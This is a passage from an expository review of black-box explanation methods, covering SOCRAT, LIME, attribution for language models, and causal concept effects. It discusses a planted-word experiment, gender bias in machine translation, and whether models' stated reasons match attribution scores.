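The second experiment with a known answer is the most convincing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took about 6,000 English-French sentence pairs with informal French, such as "tu" for "you", and added "However" to the start of each English sentence. They mixed these with a million other pairs that did not contain "however" and trained a translator on the combined set. The false association between "however" and informal French appeared in fewer than one pair in a hundred.

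The translator turned "However, you might think this is good" into a clumsy but plausible French sentence beginning "Tu peux penser". SOCRAT found a strong link from "However" to "Tu" and "peux", which no rule of French would explain. It also found no link between "you" and a second "tu" later in the translation.

The attention weights were consistent with this, but a further query gives much better evidence. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed "However" and translated the rest of the sentence again, the French became formal. They changed nothing else, so that word made the difference. The experiment shows that SOCRAT can find this type of fault, although the researchers knew where to look and chose sentences likely to reveal it. It doesn't measure how often SOCRAT would miss such a fault or report one that isn't there.

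### A suspected bias

The last experiment looked for bias in Azure's English-French translation service, where the experimenters had not planted any. An English sentence about a doctor or a dancer need not indicate the person's sex, but the French translation usually has to use a masculine or feminine form. Azure tended to use the masculine for doctors, professors and people described as smart or talented, and the feminine for dancers, nurses and people described as charming or compassionate. This pattern is visible in the translations themselves. The experiment used SOCRAT to find which English words were responsible for it.

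Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola single out two links that they say grammar doesn't explain, one from "charming" to "danseuse" (a female dancer) and one from "doctor" to "ce" (the masculine "this"). French grammar does explain the second, because "ce" has to agree with the noun that follows. Replacing "doctor" with "table" would turn it into "cette" in any correct translation. The link from "charming" is more suspicious, because an adjective shouldn't decide whether the dancer is a woman. MIT News reports that "charming" influenced the choice of "danseuse" as much as "dancer" did.

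A plural sentence that required no choice of gender had much weaker links between distant words. That fits the suspicion of bias, but it doesn't show what changing the adjective would do. MIT News says only that a different adjective "might" have led to a different translation. Without a test like the removal of "However", the finding depends on whether SOCRAT's links show cause and effect.

### In what sense is it causal?

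In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside instead of waiting to see what value it takes. The average causal effect of a yes/no variable x on an outcome y is

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E is the average and do(x = 1) means that somebody has set x to 1. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, start from this definition and propose to explain neural networks with it directly.

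A researcher who queries a black box with an altered sentence is intervening in this sense. Because the researcher chose the input, no hidden factor could have determined both the input and the output. If a translator always gives the same output for the same input but translates two sentences differently, the difference between the sentences caused the difference between the translations.

A claim about a single word requires more. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, define an intervention on a variable as one that directly affects that variable and no other. They call an intervention that changes two variables together "fat-hand", and most of the sentences SOCRAT generates are fat-hand interventions. For example, "Producers said they looked forward to his cities" changes two words of the original. If the translation changes too, we can't tell from this sentence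 alone which word caused which change.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but the prediction fails, and Sofia objects that he also set A to 1. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when A behaves as Sofia's model predicts, no experiment could ever prove the model wrong, so her objection is dangerous even though it sounds fair. With text, one can easily avoid this problem by changing a single word, leaving all the others in place, and verifying this before looking at the output, but the autoencoder doesn't follow that rule.

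Chattopadhyay and colleagues object to SOCRAT by name, arguing that regression learns correlations, which may differ greatly from causation. This objection is too general, since each weight in the food example was an average causal effect because every combination of words appeared equally often. The more specific problem with SOCRAT is that the generator determines which words change together, and the regression records only part of what changed.

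### Two words that always vanish together

Consider the sentence "The dancer is charming", and suppose that the translator chooses "danseuse" because of "dancer" alone. Suppose also that the generator always keeps both "dancer" and "charming" or replaces both. A hundred generated sentences might then look like this:

| Sentences | "dancer" kept | "charming" kept | "danseuse" in output |
|---|---|---|---|
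| 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| 40 | no | no | no |

The two input columns are identical, so the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. If the best sum is 3, then 3 for "dancer" and 0 for "charming" fits as well as 1.5 for each. The prior favours the equal split because it penalizes the square of each coefficient's distance from the centre of the bell curve. With a centre of zero, the penalties are proportional to 3² + 0² = 9 and 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The regression therefore gives each word 1.5, although the translator uses only one of them. Moving the centre changes both penalties by the same amount, so the equal split still has the smaller penalty.

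*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves the corresponding result for linear regression. If two predictors are identical, any strictly convex penalty gives them the same coefficient. One example is the ridge penalty, which is equivalent to a bell-curve prior. Lasso, which LIME can use to choose words, does not have this property. Its penalty is the same however the credit is divided between identical predictors, and when predictors are highly correlated, it tends to keep just one, chosen arbitrarily.

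More sentences of the same kind would improve the estimate of the sum of the two coefficients but not of the difference between them, so the standard deviation of each coefficient would never fall below about 71 per cent of its starting value. A careful user might notice the wide intervals, but the grouping step treats each link's interval separately and loses the information that if one coefficient is high, the other must be low. It would probably put "charming" in the same group as "danseuse".

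An unbiased translator could therefore produce the pattern that MIT News describes, with "charming" as influential as "dancer". Azure may still have been biased, since the generator probably separated the two words in some sentences and Azure's choices of gender did follow stereotypes. But we would see equal influence if the generator had failed to separate the words, so we can't tell from the graph whether Azure was biased.

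### Changes the regression does not record

The regression's inputs record which original words are missing, but not what replaced them. "The dancer is tall" and "The dancer is graceful" get the same row of ones and zeros, even if the translator makes one dancer male and the other female. The coefficient for "charming" therefore depends on which replacements the generator writes.

The rows don't record word order either. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so they have identical rows, but they need different translations. Similarly, if the translator switches to a synonym in its output, the regression treats the original word as absent, just as it would if the meaning had changed.

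Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study it in the effects of texts on human readers. Texts with factual errors, for example, may also be more inflammatory, so a simple comparison could blame the errors for reactions to the tone. Lin and colleagues define the isolated effect of a feature as the average change in the outcome when the feature is switched on while the rest of the text follows the same distribution either way. To estimate it they need a numerical summary of the rest of the text, and any summary leaves something out. They derive a limit on the damage:

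(bias)² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

In this formula, σ² is the average squared error in predicting the outcome. The term ν² is large when the rest of the text almost determines whether the feature is present. The two C terms represent how much the omitted language could explain, and the researcher has to assume their values.

A richer summary tends to reduce σ² but increase ν². SOCRAT would face the same trade-off if it recorded every new word. Fewer changes would be missing from the data, but with only 100 sentences, many new words would occur once or twice, too rarely to estimate their effects. In the extreme case, as with "dancer" and "charming", we can tell whether one word is present from whether the other is.

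LIME's random deletions easily separate pairs of words, but they leave sentence fragments. The autoencoder produces more natural sentences, but it changes words together. Changing one word by hand can avoid both problems, but it may miss effects that require two changes, as the food example showed. He et al. found something similar in translation. Scoring words by erasing them one at a time beat their gradient method when they tested the scores by removing a single word, but did worse when they removed two or more.

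For a suspected bias like the one in Azure, the most useful approach is to treat SOCRAT's links as suggestions and test them with a few more queries. One could keep "The dancer is" and try a dozen adjectives after it. If "danseuse" appeared with "charming" but "danseur" with "clever", this would show without the regression that the adjective had changed the gender.

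## How are the outputs of today's language models explained from outside?

SOCRAT needs only the text that a translator returns. A language model also computes probabilities, which some interfaces report. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the chosen token is added to the input for the next step. An outsider can use these probabilities to measure influences too small to change the wording of the reply. But each step produces a new set of probabilities, so the outsider must first decide which to explain.

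### One token or a whole answer

The simplest choice is the probability of a single token. The model is then a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, and LIME or single deletions work as before. To explain a whole answer, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use its log-probability:

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the sum runs over the answer's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and deleting a word from the prompt lowers the second probability to 0.2. The probability of the answer falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and its log-probability falls by log 4, or about 1.39. The whole drop comes from the second token,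 which a reader could not tell from the total alone.

This test has to keep the original answer fixed, so the experimenter supplies it with the altered prompt and reads off the probabilities without letting the model generate new text. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that generating a new answer would address a different question.

Even the choice between a probability and its logarithm can affect the explanation. Nguyen explained the same tokens both ways using Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The two rankings of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.47. Single deletions give the same ranking either way, because the deletion that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-probability.

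If the interface returns only text, one can estimate how likely a short answer is by repeating the question and counting how often that answer comes back. With 100 repetitions, an estimate near 50 per cent has a standard error of five percentage points, so small effects are hard to detect. Long answers rarely come back word for word, so the experimenter must judge whether a new reply means the same thing.

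### The smallest context that is enough

In 2021, Vafa and colleagues proposed greedy rationalization, which looks for the smallest set of earlier words from which a model would still predict the same next word. Trying every set would take too long, so the algorithm starts with no words, repeatedly adds the earlier word that most increases the probability of the next word, and stops when the next word becomes the model's top prediction.

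Suppose the target word is "bark" and the rationale already contains "dogs". Adding "The" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "hungry" gives 0.13, and "loud" gives 0.41, so the algorithm adds "loud". In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, the rationale for "constitutionality" was "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", but not "on Tuesday".

The algorithm gives the model very incomplete texts, so Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on texts with random words missing. They then tested GPT-2 on prompts built from fifteen kinds of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. One prompt mentions Japan, includes a digression about a bad dream, and ends just before the name of the capital. Across all fifteen kinds, the rationales had 7.1 tokens on average, compared with 14.5 for the best of six methods that use gradients or attention.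 In 43 per cent of cases, the rationales included no words from the digression, compared with at most 13 per cent for the other methods.

Someone who can only query a commercial model can't prepare it in this way. There may also be more than one sufficient rationale. In the food example, the algorithm would choose "food" and stop, because that word alone makes the model output 1. It would not report that "about" and "everything" would be enough without it.

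### Averaging over possible replacements

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid incomplete texts by treating one token of the prompt as unknown. Its score is

A = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with this token unknown) ]

The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely each one is. Language models predict a token only from the tokens before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate these weights. Each weight is proportional to the token's probability given the earlier tokens, multiplied by the probability of the later tokens once that token is in place.

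Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 when the prompt contains "black". If the rest of the prompt makes "black" only 25 per cent likely, and the answer would be impossible with any other word, the answer's average probability is 0.2 and the score is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the rest of the prompt instead makes the word 95 per cent likely, as "Supreme" might for "Court", the average is 0.76 and the score is only 0.05, although the answer is still impossible without the word. A token can therefore score near zero because the model could predict it from the others, even when the answer depends on it.

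A negative score means the answer would be more probable, on average, with some other token. Shilpika and colleagues found one when they gave a small Llama model a text labelled "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model's answer included the right year but was garbled. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured the ending of "Sentence" in its place. This led them to change the label to "Sentence", and the model then gave a more coherent answer, though one case proves little about the method in general.

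The method takes a lot of computation, since a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 give a million altered prompts to score. It also needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, which Shilpika and colleagues describe as easy to obtain when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. In their very small test, of seven prompts on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, the method usually matched or came close to five others, including LIME.

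### Learning from the text alone

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* presents a method for interfaces that return only text. It trains two small networks on the target model's replies. One network gives each prompt and reply a number called their energy, which should be low if the two belong together. This network is trained to distinguish real pairs from false ones, such as the same prompt with a reply from a person or another model, or part of a prompt with part of the wrong reply.

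The other network, the interpreter, marks the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen sentence of the reply. Its training minimizes

E(marked sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + penalty for marking many sentences

where E is the energy and the target is the chosen sentence. The marked sentences should fit the target and the remaining ones should not.

Training the energy method's interpreter takes 20,000 queries, after which it needs no more to explain a prompt. A text-only version of LIME, which removes sentences from the prompt and measures how much the reply deteriorates, used 1,000 queries for each prompt. The energy method therefore uses fewer queries in total for more than 20 prompts.

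The energy method isn't more accurate than text-only LIME, at least on the task of writing biographies from lists of facts. The experimenters sent the target model only the facts that the explanation marked, then only the others, and a separate model judged whether each new biography implied the target sentence. A good explanation should produce a large gap between the two biographies' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.11 with the energy method, 0.13 with text-only LIME, and −0.24 with randomly chosen facts. The result depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. When the experimenters measured similarity of meaning between sentences instead, the gap was 0.02 for the energy method and 0.30 for LIME. Simply matching words in the facts with words in the biography, which doesn't require querying the model, scored 0.24.

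The energy network also learns only which sentences tend to go together. For one sentence of a reply about why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", the interpreter gave "Explain like I'm five" a score of 0.82. Google's Gemini scored the same prompt and gave 0.80 to the question itself. Removing "Explain like I'm five" and asking again several times would show its influence better than either score.

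### "Black" or "Le chien est"?

To explain a word in the output, one must also decide whether the words the model has already written can receive credit for it. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every word before "noir" is eligible, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict it. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes to "black". One can also explain the whole French sentence at once and divide the credit for it among the words of the prompt.

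These attributions answer different questions, so they can all be right. Nguyen calls the choices behind an attribution its contract. A contract specifies the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output in question, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that the prompt didn't matter when most of the credit goes to the model's own words. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and an attribution gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. An attribution restricted to the source document might still point to a misleading passage there. A developer who commits the fallacy might overlook the document and try to change how the model chooses its words.

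Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how credit was divided among tokens when an open model called OLMoE answered 120 short factual questions. The model's own words received 29 per cent of the credit and the question 25 per cent. Much of the rest went to tokens that only mark the format of the conversation. When the model's own words could not receive credit, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed, and only about half of the top five stayed the same.

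Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's internals, but an outsider who can get the model's probabilities for chosen text could run a similar test. They could supply "Le chien est", replace "black" with "white" in the prompt, and measure how far the probability of "noir" falls. However, fixing the French words hides some influences. If they replaced "dog" with "car" and let the model translate again, it should write "La voiture est noire", with the feminine form of the adjective. If they kept "Le chien est", it would probably still write "noir" to match the masculine noun. "Dog" affects the adjective's form through "chien", so fixing "chien" blocks that effect.

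### Changing a concept and its consequences

The same problem arises with questions about people. An applicant might ask whether a model would have rated her differently if she were a man. Her gender may show in her name, a pronoun or her career history, so no single word stands for it. Changing her gender might also change other facts about her.

A structural causal model makes these consequences explicit. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines such a model by giving each variable an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and, usually, a noise term for influences outside the model. An intervention on one variable overrides its equation, and the change passes to the variables that depend on it.

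Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, use such models to build a benchmark for explanations. One of their datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. The equation for the nurse's department is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

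Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is a code from 0 to 3. The result is also a code, limited to the range 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatric care. The numbers are not estimates of how hospitals work.

One of the nurses is James, an African American man (race code 0) who works in psychiatric care. If his noise term is 0.8, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. For a woman with the same noise term, the sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1, so she works in intensive care. Toker and colleagues pair James's interview with one in which the nurse is a woman and works in intensive care.

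The equation for violence includes 0.5 × (gender + department). Before rounding, changing James's gender lowers the result by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 through the department. Someone who edited only the words that reveal his gender would miss half of this effect.

A concept effect applies the same reasoning to the classifier's predictions. The average effect, CaCE (causal concept effect), and the individual effect, ICaCE, are

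CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

ICaCE = f(x̃) − f(x)

Here f is the classifier, X is a text drawn from the causal model, and C is a concept that changes from c to c′. The original text is x, and x̃ is its counterfactual, the text that the same noise would have produced after the change. Suppose the classifier gives James probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for no violence, verbal violence and physical violence, and gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the counterfactual. The ICaCE is then +0.1, +0.3 and −0.4. If the classifier ignored the department, changing it would add nothing to these numbers, regardless of the equation for violence. CaCE averages over many texts, so it can be close to zero when large individual effects go in opposite directions.

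### How well do explanations recover concept effects?

For an earlier benchmark, CEBaB, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one concept. Toker and colleagues instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write both the original and the counterfactual text from lists of concept values. For the counterfactual, they kept the noise terms, changed one concept, recalculated the others and gave GPT-4o the new list. They also used the same personal details and outline for both texts and set GPT-4o to always pick the most likely token, because otherwise the second text might have been completely different.

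The counterfactual changes more than James's gender. The original interview includes his name, but the counterfactual just says "Nurse". If the classifier reacts to the missing name, that reaction counts towards the effect of gender. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the causal model, so by their definition the missing name is a consequence of changing the gender, not an error.

The other two datasets are forum posts about symptoms, which a classifier uses to predict a disease, and job applicants' personal statements, which it rates for quality. The three datasets have 3,247 pairs of texts in total, and the texts average more than 300 words. Thirteen annotators rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility.

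Toker and colleagues compared eight methods on five models. Some methods ask a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rewrite the text so that a concept takes a new value. Matching methods search a collection for the three most similar texts that already have that value, and compare the classifier's predictions for them with its prediction for the original. They differ in how they measure similarity. Two other methods need access to the model's internals. One erases a concept from them, and the other uses Shapley values to divide credit among concepts, but only for a whole dataset.

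| Method | Average error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept | 0.65 | 0.46 |

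The error combines three measures of distance from the true ICaCE, and a perfect explanation would score 0. For the last column, Toker and colleagues checked whether the explanation correctly ranked the effects of pairs of concept changes for each label. A perfect explanation would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5. They could test erasure only on the disease dataset, so erasure's scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

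The best method gets about a quarter of these comparisons wrong, and its average error is low partly because one of the five classifiers resembles the method's own encoder. Both are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, and the encoder is trained to predict the same labels as the classifier being explained. The error is only 0.16 for the DeBERTa classifier, but it is 0.48 for GPT-4o, barely better than the next method's 0.52. An outsider who wants to explain a commercial model should expect an error closer to the GPT-4o result.

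It can also miss an important concept. For one classifier of nurse interviews, the concepts with the largest average effects were gender, department and age, but the best matching method listed seniority in place of department.

Rewriting ranked the effects no better than chance, although it had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that a language model can score well on CEBaB by editing as people do. In their own datasets, Gemini had no information showing that a female nurse would be more likely to work in a different department, whereas matching uses texts that follow the datasets' equations. Telling Gemini which concepts could change didn't help. On the job applications, the error was 0.57 with that instruction and 0.54 when Gemini was told to keep every other concept fixed. The paper nevertheless calls the instruction with the higher error the best and uses it in the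 main comparison, so rewriting may be slightly better than the table suggests.

Rewriting may still be the right tool for the narrower question of whether a classifier reacts to the word "male" itself. Answering that question requires keeping the department the same, and LIBERTy doesn't test it.

Toker and colleagues also measured each model's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the sizes of the changes in its probabilities. Changing an applicant's age moved GPT-4o's probabilities by a total of 0.36, compared with 0.91 in the causal model. They suggest that GPT-4o's makers trained it to ignore such characteristics. But unlike three of the other models, GPT-4o had no training on these datasets, so it may never have learned that age predicted the rating.

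Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true equations. Bjøru and colleagues suggest considering all the equations that fit the data and reporting a range for the effect instead of one number. The range is wider when the data rule out fewer equations, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the causal model.

### Do a model's stated reasons match its attributions?

Asking a language model for its reasons is much easier. Admoni and colleagues compared stated reasons with attributions for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations, all from two small Llama models. They calculated how much each word of the question contributed to the log-probability of the model's answer. They then had the model explain its answer and calculated how much each word of the question contributed to the log-probability of that explanation. If the same words mattered most both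 times, the two rankings of the words would have a correlation near 1.

The average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with a form of Integrated Gradients. The correlation also varied between explanations of the same answer. In one set of questions, the worst of five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. Correlations weren't consistently higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

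These low numbers are weak evidence that the stated reasons were false. They measure which words influenced the writing of an explanation, and those may not be the words it gives as reasons. An explanation may also define terms or reject other options, so even an accurate one would draw on parts of the question that had little influence on the choice of answer.

The attribution methods also disagreed with each other. Admoni and colleagues used both to rank the five explanations of each answer, and the two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When they trained a model to produce explanations that scored well with LIME, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21 on one dataset. But such gains mostly disappeared when they switched to the other attribution method, so a higher score doesn't show that the model's explanations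 had become more accurate about how it reached its answers.

Removing the parts of a prompt that a model names as important gives more direct evidence. In the biography test, *Sentence-Level Attribution* also asked the models themselves to score the facts. Llama's choices produced a gap of 0.07, about half that of text-only LIME. Google's Gemma 2 9B did better than LIME, with a gap of 0.29 against 0.25. But on the similarity measure, Gemma's gap was −0.07 and LIME's was 0.30.

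When a language model's stated reason and an attribution disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose a model behaved like the food example and gave "food" as its reason for outputting 1. Deleting one word at a time would give all three words an importance of zero, which would seem to contradict the stated reason, even though "food" alone is enough to produce the output. If the model had given only "about" as its reason, the deletion scores would be the same, but the reason would be wrong. Testing each word by itself would distinguish the two cases, since the model outputs 1 for "food" and 0 for "about".

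## What do LIME's weights measure, and how stable are they?

LIME fits its surrogate to random perturbations, so two runs on the same text give slightly different weights. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that as the number of perturbations grows, the weights settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves the same for tabular data. LIME measures these fixed values, and any one explanation estimates them. Neither proof covers the step in which LIME keeps only K features.

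### What a word's weight settles on

The result is simplest for a long text and a bandwidth so wide that every perturbation counts equally. For a word *j*, the weight is then approximately

weight of j ≈ 3 × (mean output when j is present − the average of such means over all the words)

LIME gives a word a positive weight if the model's output tends to be higher on perturbations that keep that word than on those that keep a typical word.

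Suppose a model outputs 1 if "refund" is present and 0 otherwise. When "refund" is present, the mean output is 1. When some other word is present, "refund" is also present about two thirds of the time, because a perturbation that keeps one word probably removes few words overall. The weight of "refund" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the weight of every other word is 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0, so LIME describes this model correctly.

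The limiting weights are also additive, so if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its limiting weights are the sums of theirs. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. This no longer holds exactly when LIME keeps only K words, because a word that narrowly misses the list for each model may belong on the list for their sum.

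The food example shows how to use this property. If we write 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the model is

food + about × everything − food × about × everything

In a long text with a wide bandwidth, a product of *p* words adds about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) to the weight of each of those words and almost nothing to the weights of others. The three terms contribute 1, 0.5 and −0.3 to each of their words, so "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME on this model 100 times with default settings, using a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, and the weights clustered around the theoretical values for those settings.

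They also analyzed linear text models, which multiply each word's score by a coefficient and add up the results. The score, called TF-IDF, is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere, and the scores are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. LIME's weight is then about

1.36 × coefficient × score

A word with a coefficient of 2 and a score of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the output but gets a weight of about 0.82, because the scores are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. When LIME deletes some words, the scores of the remaining ones rise, so each contributes more in the perturbations than in the original text. This inflates every word's weight by about the same factor, so the ranking is still right. But a reader can't tell whether a word has a high weight because the model has a large coefficient for it or because it is prominent in this text.

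The factor of 1.36 assumes a wide bandwidth and a text in which no word's score dominates. It matched experiments at the default bandwidth but was too high at a fifth of that bandwidth.

### A word that changes sign

The bandwidth can change the sign of a weight as well as its size. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative weight when the software's bandwidth setting is about 10 and a positive one when it is above 20, as it is at the default of 25. A user would therefore conclude that "came" raised the model's output at the default setting but lowered it at 10.

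At LIME's default kernel width of 25, a perturbed text that has lost half its words counts half as much as the full text. At a width of 10, it counts only about 1 per cent as much. The narrower width therefore measures a word's effect on the prediction in a nearly complete text, while the default also includes its effect in fragments.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. LIME deletes words the same way whatever the bandwidth, so a user can save the perturbations and the model's outputs, then refit the surrogate at several bandwidths without querying the model again. If the sign of a word's weight changes between bandwidths, any claim that the word counted for or against the prediction should include the bandwidth used.

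### The food example with a narrow neighbourhood

We can see the effect of a very narrow bandwidth by fitting the surrogate to just four texts: "food about everything" and the three texts with one word missing. The food model outputs 1 for all four. The only linear surrogate that fits them exactly has an intercept of 1 and a weight of zero for every word. R² can't be used to detect that anything is missing, because the outputs have no variation for the surrogate to reproduce.

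Intermediate bandwidths give intermediate weights. In the table below, the full text and the texts with one word missing count fully, the texts with two words missing count by the fraction in the first column, and the empty text doesn't count.

| Share given to texts missing two words | food | about | everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
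| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relative sizes of the weights also change. "Food" has three times the weight of "about" in the first row but roughly one and a half times in the second.

All of these fits are correct, but they measure different things. The zeros show that deleting any one word from this text would not change the output. The first row, which matches the equal-weight fit of all eight subsets, gives the average difference in output between texts with the word and texts without it. The zeros are therefore useful for checking whether a small edit would change the prediction, but not for finding which words the model responds to. "Importance" can mean either quantity, so a list of weights is ambiguous unless the bandwidth comes with it.

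### False patterns in tables

Garreau and von Luxburg show that when LIME explains a linear model of tabular data, the weight of a bin is the model's coefficient multiplied by a difference: the mean value in the bin that contains the original value, minus the average of the other bins' means.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the original value is 1. With the default four bins, 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which has a mean of 2.5. The other bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83. The weight is therefore 3.33 times the coefficient. With five bins, 1 falls in the middle bin, which has a mean of 0. The other four means also average 0, so the weight is 0 and the feature disappears from the explanation, however large its coefficient is.

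*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, found that the choice of bandwidth could make a feature disappear in the same way. Otherwise, the weights for a linear model were proportional to how quickly its output changes with each feature.

Models built from decision trees cause a different problem. Imagine a model that outputs 1 for applicants who are in both the youngest quarter and the highest-earning quarter, and 0 for everyone else. LIME explains the prediction for a young applicant in the lowest-earning quarter, which is 0. With a wide bandwidth, the weight of "youngest quarter" is the average output for perturbations in that quarter minus the average for the others:

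1/4 − 0 = 0.25

At this applicant's low income, the model outputs 0 at any age, so youth did not raise the score, although the explanation suggests it did. The weight is a correct average over all incomes, but it is wrong to read it as a statement about this applicant.

A narrower bandwidth wouldn't solve this. The tabular version of LIME measures distance by counting the features that change bins, so the next income quartile is as far away as the highest one. As the bandwidth shrinks, only perturbations that match the applicant's bin on every feature count, and all the feature weights go to zero.

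Garreau and von Luxburg found such patterns with a tree trained on a surface that was flat except for one bump. At two points far from the bump, LIME still gave a large weight to the coordinate they shared with it. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the problem to be less visible in tables with many features, where fewer points line up like this. They also prove that a feature the model never uses gets a weight of zero in the limit, so the false patterns involve features that matter somewhere, but not for the case being explained.

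Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME can give weight to features that have no effect on the case being explained, and that this is a basic limitation of the method, not a failure of sampling. Their example is a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is at most zero, and features 3 and 4 when it is above zero. For a case where feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 have no effect. But if half of LIME's perturbations make feature 6 positive, feature 3 gets about half the weight it would have if the model always used it. Taking more samples would make the estimate of that weight more precise, but the weight would still be misleading.

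### Three reasons why explanations change

An explanation can change because LIME drew different perturbations, because someone chose different settings, or because the input changed slightly. Researchers call all three instability, but they have different remedies. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* scores the first and third separately. Its "stability" is the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same input, and its "regularity" is the similarity between an input's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data.

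Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested how random sampling and sampling width affect LIME. They used a decision tree to divide artificial data into six regions, in each of which three of eight features determined the label. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on a point from each region. LIME's top three features varied between runs, and they tended to be the features the tree used to divide the data instead of the ones that mattered inside the region. In one region, sampling from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide recovered the three correct features, which more runs at the original width would not have done.

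Small changes to the input matter most in tabular data, where they can move a value into a different bin. In the four-bin example above, a value of 0.1 gets a weight of 3.33 times the coefficient and −0.1 gets −3.33 times the coefficient, even though the linear model's output barely changes. The values 0.1 and 4.9 produce much more different outputs, but they get the same explanation because they are in the same bin. A sudden change in an explanation may therefore come from LIME's bins, but it may also be correct if the model behaves differently on the two inputs.

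### Are 5,000 perturbations enough?

More perturbations reduce only the randomness from sampling. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights will be within ε of their limits, with a probability of at least 1 − η, if the number of perturbations *n* is at least of the order of

max(M² d⁹ e^(10/ν²), M d⁵ e^(5/ν²)) × log(8d/η) / ε²

Here M is an upper bound on the size of the model's output (1 for a probability), *d* is the number of distinct words, and ν is the software's bandwidth setting divided by 100. The error ε is the distance between the whole list of estimated weights and the list of their limits. Halving ε takes four times as many perturbations.

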